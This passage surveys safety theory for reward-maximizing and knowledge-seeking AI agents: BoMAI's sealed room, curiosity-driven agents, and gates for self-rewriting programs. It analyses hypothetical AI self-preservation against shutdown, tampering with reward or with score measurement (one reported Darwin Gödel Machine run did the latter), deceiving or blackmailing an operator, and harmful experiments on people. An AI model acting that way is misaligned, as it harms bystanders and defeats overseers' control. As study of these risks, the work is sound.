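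Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. Mentee may also destroy itself when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly concludes that an action the mentor has never taken would bring high reward. A mentor could prevent this by vetoing dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider that a better solution if the mentor can recognize the danger, but they doubt that a mentor always can. People avoid many disastrous sequences of actions only because they would never think of anything so complicated or unfamiliar, and they might not recognize the danger if an agent proposed one.

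### BoMAI and the sealed room

A mentor makes exploration safer but does not stop a reward maximizer from taking control of its reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) address both problems with an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They call an agent "unambitious" if it has no reason to seek power in the outside world.

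BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Work proceeds in episodes of fixed length, and BoMAI maximizes only its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps. Its actions can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when the episode is already over, so gaining power outside the room would not increase the reward it maximizes.

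BoMAI explores in whole episodes, during which a human mentor chooses its actions. The probability that an episode is exploratory is proportional to the expected information gain, capped at 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the mentor takes over less and less often. They also prove that BoMAI's reward per episode is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

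The room alone does not make BoMAI unambitious, because its reward is ambiguous in the same way as in the 2022 argument about advanced agents. The agent could model the reward as either the number the operator types or the number in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the door opens. If it believed the second model, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later altered the memory.

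The prior must therefore favour the first model. Cohen and colleagues let each world-model use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during an episode, and make its initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens. If β is 0.01, three extra cells reduce a model's initial weight by a factor of a million.

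They call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on any outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. The safety theorem is:

as β → 0, P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI uses only benign models) → 1

The proof works by elimination. BoMAI plans with its most probable model, which eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's own actions very accurately. By assumption, every model that is this accurate but not benign needs more memory than the true one. If β is small enough, BoMAI will probably stop planning with such models at some point, which leaves only benign ones.

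The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about memory. To support it, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) examined the better-than-average programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. They offer this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. The finding is indirect evidence for a claim about every accurate model of a room and the world around it. The theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer that runs the algorithm, and that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

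Nobody could run BoMAI, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The theorem holds only in the limit, so it does not cover the early episodes, when BoMAI may still believe the wrong model. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn quickly that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world, but they call this argument hand-waving. Reducing β strengthens the guarantee but also reduces the true model's initial weight. The proven upper bound on how often BoMAI needs its mentor is inversely proportional to that weight, so the bound rises.

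An agent can also do harm without seeking power. BoMAI gets its reward for convincing the operator, so it may propose a drug that looks effective but is not. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception correctable because the operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the drug, though they would have to ask before anyone took it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter worry more about blackmail, since BoMAI could demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside the room. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once the door opens. This is a good answer to an open threat, because the operator is alerted to the danger, but not to a harmful instruction that looks like ordinary advice.

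### Other people as part of the experiment

The theorem about asymptotically optimal agents also covers events other than the agent's destruction. Suppose the event is the agent opening a valve that fills the next building with gas. If the valve stays within reach and the No Heaven Assumption holds, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will eventually open it, because it can't rule out that the next try leads to perfect reward. The proof doesn't depend on whom the event harms. Designers can prevent this event by welding the valve shut, which makes the event inaccessible.

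This formal result about danger to bystanders applies to reward maximizers that explore enough, such as Inq. The public debate about whether a pure knowledge seeker would harm people is separate and has not involved theorems.

### Would a curious agent protect people?

In a talk in July 2023, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would try to build a "maximally curious", truth-seeking AI. According to Fortune (2023), he expected an AI that was trying to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity". His reason, according to an earlier Fortune report (2023), was that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes a similar comparison between the Earth and Mars.

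The theory gives this argument some support. KL-KSA has a reason to preserve anything that still holds information it cannot get elsewhere. People differ from one another and keep doing new things, and if they went extinct, the agent could never learn what it had not yet learned from them. If it is unsure how much remains to be learned, it may do best to leave them alone for now. This follows from its utility function only if living people really are an irreplaceable source of information, which is an assumption about the world.

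*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues by contrast that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

Musk compares humanity with barren rock, while his critics compare it with whatever else the agent could build from the same resources. An agent that maximizes expected information makes the second comparison. Suppose it would learn 3 bits a day from a village and 5 from a field of instruments on the same land. If the agent can put the instruments on Mars just as easily, it has no reason to disturb the village. If land is scarce, it will clear the village, perhaps after studying it until little remains to learn. No theorem shows which case is closer to the real world.

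Information gain also differs from what people usually mean by "interesting". KL-KSA gains nothing from observing a person whose choices are random noise, or one it can already predict. By choosing its hypotheses, its designers decide which differences between people count as knowledge, as in the earlier example of the shuffled cards. Even an agent that valued people highly as a subject of study might preserve only a few of them, or only detailed records of them.

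The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes wanting the truth as a means to other goals, as most people do, from wanting it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. An agent that wants the truth as a means will treat people according to its other goals, so its curiosity does not determine whether it is safe. KL-KSA wants the truth for its own sake but, unlike the child, has no preferred subject.

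### Experiments, resources and shutdown

A knowledge seeker's interest in people may itself be dangerous. Suppose KL-KSA is 99 per cent sure that a healthy volunteer will stay healthy if left alone. It can learn at most 0.08 bits by watching the volunteer for another day. It also has an untested drug, and considers it equally likely that the drug always cures or always kills. It would learn a full bit by testing the drug on the volunteer, so it does. Its utility function does not penalize the volunteer's death. The agent would hold back only if it could learn enough from the living volunteer later, and if it had a thousand similar volunteers, losing one would hardly reduce what it could learn.

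The claim that KL-KSA would seize resources is less formal. Cohen and colleagues summarize Omohundro's argument as the claim that an agent with a goal will probably seek a position from which any goal is easier to achieve. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, a set of tests for language-model agents, also remark that seeking knowledge can be a component of seeking power. Neither work proves that KL-KSA would seize resources. The idealized agent has unlimited computation, so it doesn't need more computers to think. It would still benefit from more telescopes and laboratories in any world where these reveal something new. The total it can learn is finite, so its demand for instruments should eventually fade, but this offers little safety if that total includes everything about the Earth.

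The argument that KL-KSA would resist shutdown is stronger, because the agent assigns a permanent shutdown exactly the same value as an inescapable trap. It will prevent a permanent shutdown if it can do so without losing more information than it saves. It would have less reason to prevent a short pause, since it could continue its research afterwards. Whether it could overcome the people trying to shut it down depends on its abilities and theirs, which the theory doesn't specify.

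Designers could try to put a knowledge seeker under BoMAI's restrictions, sealing it in a room and having its utility count only what it learns before the door opens, so that it would gain nothing from events it caused outside. However, BoMAI's safety theorem does not cover this agent, which could still experiment on the operator in the room with it.

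## Testing self-rewrites instead of proving them, 2011–2026

A program that rewrites itself is also exploring, and it may not be able to undo the result. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Later self-improving programs test their rewrites instead, and several theorists have since worked out what such tests can and cannot guarantee.

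### From proof search to an archive of agents

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried to build a Gödel machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), they drew on their experience building a virtual machine to run the first version written in self-referential code, and showed that different methods of proof search lead to different Gödel machines. Their 2012 chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, deals with the more basic problem of how a running program can inspect and change itself. To prove that a switch at a particular moment is worthwhile, the machine needs both its source code and an exact description of the computation it is in the middle of. Both papers are about how to build such a machine, not about useful rewrites that one had proved and carried out.

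Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts from a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The language model never changes. The agent rewrites only the program around it, such as the tools and the instructions the model receives. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
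2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and makes it in a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts tasks from a coding benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can add a child agent to its archive even if the child scores lower than its parent, because the child may have better descendants. A Gödel machine can also accept a temporary loss, but it would first have to prove that the loss will lead to a greater gain later, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the agent and tests its descendants.

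In 2025, the best agent's score rose over 80 rounds from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. In a separate experiment, an agent raised its score on one measure by interfering with the measurement instead of fixing the problem.

Even a score obtained without cheating depends partly on luck. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, an agent that can solve half of all such tasks will often score anywhere from 46 to 54 per cent. If a system tries enough edits, some useless ones will look like improvements.

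### A budget for mistakes

Suppose an agent proposes 100 useless edits, and its gate tests each one independently at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent, so the gate has a 99.4 per cent chance of accepting at least one. If each test has only a 0.05 per cent chance of passing a useless edit, this falls to 4.9 per cent.

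Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a gate around this calculation. The designers choose a total risk δ for the machine's whole life, such as 5 per cent, and the gate gives each test a share of it. If they know there will be 100 tests, they can divide the risk equally. If they don't know how many there will be, the k-th test can receive

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

which gives 2.5 per cent to the first test, 0.83 per cent to the second and 0.42 per cent to the third. These shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests there are.

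The guarantee holds because the chance of ever accepting a bad edit is at most the sum of the chances of doing so at each test, and this sum is at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, which matters because every accepted edit affects what the machine proposes next. But each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, so the gate has to fix the candidate and the error level before collecting fresh evidence. A rejected edit also uses up its share of δ, and restarting the program must not restore it.

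The gate can run each test as a series of bets, starting with an imaginary $1. Before comparing the old and new versions on each fresh task, it stakes a fixed fraction of its money on the new version. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the $1 ever grows to $40 is at most 1 in 40. The gate can therefore accept an edit at the 2.5 per cent level once it has $40, however often it checks the total.

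A "bad" edit here includes one that makes no difference. If the utility function stays the same, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every accepted edit is a real improvement and that the machine never gets worse. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will improve, since a gate that rejects every edit also satisfies it.

This guarantee is weaker than the Gödel machine's because it allows some error and covers a narrower comparison. The Gödel machine compares a rewrite with everything its search might find later, whereas the statistical gate compares only two versions on a specified set of tasks. If an accepted edit changes the tasks the machine then encounters, the guarantee requires a new argument that the evidence still applies. The machine also cannot rewrite its evaluator or its risk budget, which Wu and colleagues place in a protected layer.

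They acknowledge that Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied much the same problem for medical software in 2021. If a regulator approves every update that is at most slightly worse than the last version, the software may keep getting worse over many updates.

### What the budget buys

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues used a program that estimates integrals and can change how finely it divides the interval. It has seven settings, and its utility is the share of 36 functions that it integrates accurately enough. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 proposed changes each.

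| Gate | Trials with at least one bad change | Final success rate | Comparisons per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever looks better on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Test each change at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing prevented the errors here, but the risk budget added nothing beyond an ordinary 5 per cent test. The quick check got most of the benefit with about a ninth of the resources. When the experimenters required more accurate integrals, the quick check made no bad changes and did as well as the other two.

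In a simulation with many useless edits, the budget reduced the share of trials with a bad acceptance from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. However, nearly all the bad acceptances it prevented were of edits with no effect, so preventing them brought little benefit. The budget also made the gate miss useful edits. When even the best edits brought only small gains, the gate accepted 0.32 useful edits per trial, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary test, and the program ended up with about a quarter of the total gain.

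The useful edits fail because the tests become stricter over time. By the tenth test, the gate allows an error of only 0.045 per cent, and it detects one of these small but real gains less than 5 per cent of the time. A better statistical test would help only a little, since no test at that level with at most 512 observations could detect such a gain more than 15 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues also used the gate on a real learning system, an image classifier that they trained further at several learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment during training). The gate compared the selected version with its parent on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the parent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the change. The next candidate, trained from the accepted version, had scored 0.43 percentage points higher than its parent during development.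 On 25,000 new draws, the candidate alone was right on 401 and its parent alone on 405, and the gate rejected it.

An ordinary 5 per cent test would have led to the same two decisions. The run therefore shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but not that the budget improves the procedure. Wu and colleagues no longer count several earlier and longer runs as evidence, because the recorded statistics don't support the acceptances they had reported.

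A lifetime budget can also end improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if every test uses at most a fixed number of fresh yes-or-no observations, and the shares of the budget have a finite sum, a gate of this kind will accept only finitely many edits, even if it runs forever and good edits keep arriving. For tests with 512 observations, their upper limit on the number of accepted edits is too large to predict when improvement will stop. The machine may be able to escape the limit by collecting more evidence for each new test than for the last.

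### Edits that make learning impossible

An edit can also improve a test score while making future scores less meaningful. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can enlarge the set of models they choose from.

In their example, an agent sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 19 can give any 20 points any labels. If the agent has only 20 examples, it can then fit them perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that it has learned anything. Yet each increase in degree may have improved the fit and looked worthwhile at the time.

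Statisticians measure this freedom with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree 19 on a line, it is 20. Wang and colleagues apply it to the union of all the sets of models that the agent could reach by modifying itself. Their main result is that this union is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that, with enough examples, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best available model, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on where the data come from.

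Limiting each set separately is not enough. An agent might reach infinitely many sets that each contain a single model. Every set would then have a VC dimension of 0, but their union could still contain a model for every possible pattern of labels.

In this framework, the agent makes an edit only after proving that the edit immediately raises its utility. Requiring a proof therefore does not protect the agent's ability to learn if the proof covers only a score on the data at hand. The Gödel machine's target theorem covers the machine's whole future, so it would take a later loss of learning ability into account if the axioms implied one.

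Wang and colleagues propose a rule called Two-Gate, which accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions:

- The error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error, and τ is a margin the designers choose.
- The new models stay within a fixed collection whose VC dimension is at most K, a limit that depends on the amount of training data.

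With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the agent starts with 30 per cent error, the best model in the collection has 10 per cent error, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 edits. It can reuse the same validation set for all of them because the limit ε holds for every permitted model at once. The designers must fix the collection and the thresholds before they look at the validation data.

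The drawback is that the test is very demanding. ε is roughly √[(K + log(1/δ))/n], where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Suppose K is 20, δ is 5 per cent and the unspecified constant is 1. With 10,000 validation examples, ε is about 5 percentage points, so an edit has to reduce the error by about 10 points plus the margin. With a million examples, a reduction of about one point plus the margin is enough.

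These worst-case results assume that data come independently from one unchanging source. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalize far better than such theory predicts, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses a guarantee but may still learn well. Their proof that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn also assumes a utility function that directly rewards greater capacity.

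The rule also works only if the agent cannot weaken it. An agent that can edit the gate and wants a higher score has a reason to remove the capacity limit. Designers could add a second gate to control changes to the first, but the second gate would also need protection. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

### The program that is good only if the gate rejects it

The statistical gates estimate improvement from limited data. A more ambitious gate might determine from a program's code whether it is better. The gate would be sound if it never accepted a non-improvement, and complete if it never rejected an improvement. In October 2026, Moser and colleagues proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

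They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program, p, prints 0. Someone then proposes replacing it with a program q that works as follows:

- q runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
- If the gate accepts, q prints 0.
- If the gate rejects, q prints 1.

The program q can refer to its own code by the same technique that lets a program print itself, and it always stops because the gate always reaches a decision. Because q scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, the gate either accepts a program that is no better than p or misses an improvement.

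Another gate might judge this q correctly, for example by running it long enough to see what it prints. But the same construction produces a different program that defeats the second gate. A gate that changes its rule over time has the same problem, because for each state it can be in, some program defeats it.

The argument also works for more realistic scores, such as an agent's expected reward, as long as the score depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and at least two possible programs score differently. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding such properties. Their proof adds an explicit example of a program that exploits the gate.

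### Asking the gate for less

Moser and colleagues also prove that a gate cannot act as a searcher, which is an easier task than judging every proposal. A searcher receives a list of proposals and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. This is impossible even if the searcher can read the code of the program that generates the list.

In their construction, the list contains one new program, c, followed by endless copies of the current program p. When c runs, it first runs the searcher on this list. If the searcher picks c, then c prints 0 and is no better than p, so the searcher has failed. Otherwise c prints 1, which makes it the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has failed by returning either nothing or a copy of p.

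Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3 for every proposal. If it always stops, it can make only finitely many sequences of tosses for a given proposal. A second program could work through all of them, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is above 1/2. That program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which is impossible.

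Designers can also hide the gate's code, which makes it harder to construct the program that defeats the gate, but that program still exists. The protection may weaken over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones or from reviewers' comments.

The theorems cover only automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a human. Whether human judgement helps remains open, and a person asked to review q might be wrong about it.

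These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues stress that they do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted kinds of program. A gate fails only on certain proposals, and the theorems do not establish how often a real system would produce one. The risk should be greatest when the proposer can query the gate or learn from its decisions. If the designers hide all information about the gate from the proposer, the proposer cannot deliberately construct proposals that make it fail.

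### A time limit restores the guarantee

In practice, evaluators stop a test after a set time. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it prints 1 within T steps, the gate considers a limited number of proposals, and the generator has limited time to produce each one. A searcher can then run every proposal for T steps and return the first one that scores higher than the current program. Moser and colleagues prove that this searcher is sound and complete for the time-limited score.

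The earlier trick no longer works because the self-referential program would have to run the whole searcher before printing anything. The searcher spends up to T steps on each proposal, so the program runs out of time and scores 0. The time limit can vary between proposals, as long as the searcher can calculate it before the test begins.

Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that interact with an environment. The environment must have finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. With arbitrary real numbers, a gate may be able to approximate two scores to any precision but never establish whether one is higher or they are equal. It could still accept only edits that score higher by a clear margin.

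But the guarantee covers only the measured score. Suppose a program has six tasks and its true score is the number it eventually solves. The original version solves all six, but takes slightly longer than the test allows. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to solve another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
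| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The measured score rises with each update, so the gate accepts all three while the program loses half of its abilities. In the general version, with 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k and the true score falls from 2k to k. Better statistics would not help, because the measured gains are real. With enough data, the Statistical Gödel Machine would accept these updates too.

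This problem is more practical than that of the self-referential program because it requires no adversary and no knowledge of the gate. It does assume that late answers are worth something, since a user who never waits past the time limit loses nothing. But a similar trade-off could occur with anything the test leaves out, such as how a program behaves in rare emergencies.

Moser and colleagues recommend a short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the example, a slightly longer limit would show that the original version was best. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer learned when the longer evaluations take place.

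### What the Gödel machine gives up

Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects every rewrite is sound and one that accepts every rewrite is complete. The Gödel machine is sound as long as its axioms are true, but it is not complete.

Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires proof misses infinitely many improvements. Suppose the current program runs forever without printing anything, and a candidate prints 1 immediately. The candidate is better, but to prove this, the machine must prove that the current program will never print 1. For some programs, this is true but cannot be proved from the machine's axioms.

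Adding more axioms would not solve the problem. A computer can list everything that follows from a given set of axioms by working through all possible proofs. If such a list contained every true improvement and no false ones, we could use it to decide whether a given program p ever prints 1. We would run p while watching the list, until either p printed 1 or the list included a statement that some program that prints 1 is an improvement on p. This would solve a version of the halting problem, which no computer can do.

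### The claim that an introspective language model is a Gödel machine

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented a scheme that might seem to give language models the Gödel machine's guarantee. In it, a program reads its own source code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. They prove that the scheme is equivalent to a Gödel machine and conclude that its rewrites are globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense.

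The equivalence is correct but proves much less than it appears to. Before comparing the two, Zhang and colleagues replace the scheme's evaluator with the Gödel machine's proof check and its modification method with the Gödel machine's proof searcher. They also add the axioms and the utility function, so the original scheme keeps only its mechanism for reading and simulating its own code. The theorem therefore shows that someone could write a Gödel machine in this form. If the evaluator is a benchmark or a language model's own assessment, the theorem doesn't apply and the rewrites have no guarantee of optimality.

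They also prove that the program can eventually turn itself into any other program. The proof assumes that the evaluator accepts everything and that the program works through all possible strings in order of length, which could take an astronomical number of rewrites. It doesn't show that the program can find improvements.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a system needs this kind of introspection to keep improving itself without human help. They support this with a proof that a finite program able to make any chosen edit to itself must be able to generate a complete description of its own code. The proof assumes that nothing outside the program supplies that code. But a coding agent can often open the files that contain its program, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Such an agent can still improve itself, though Zhang and colleagues would say it is not fully autonomous.

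They found only partial forms of introspection in current language models, and no evidence that any model meets their formal conditions. They point out that many self-improvement loops level off after a few rounds, which fits their conjecture, but they mention another cause. Models trained on their own output gradually lose variety, and this would happen even to a model with perfect knowledge of itself.
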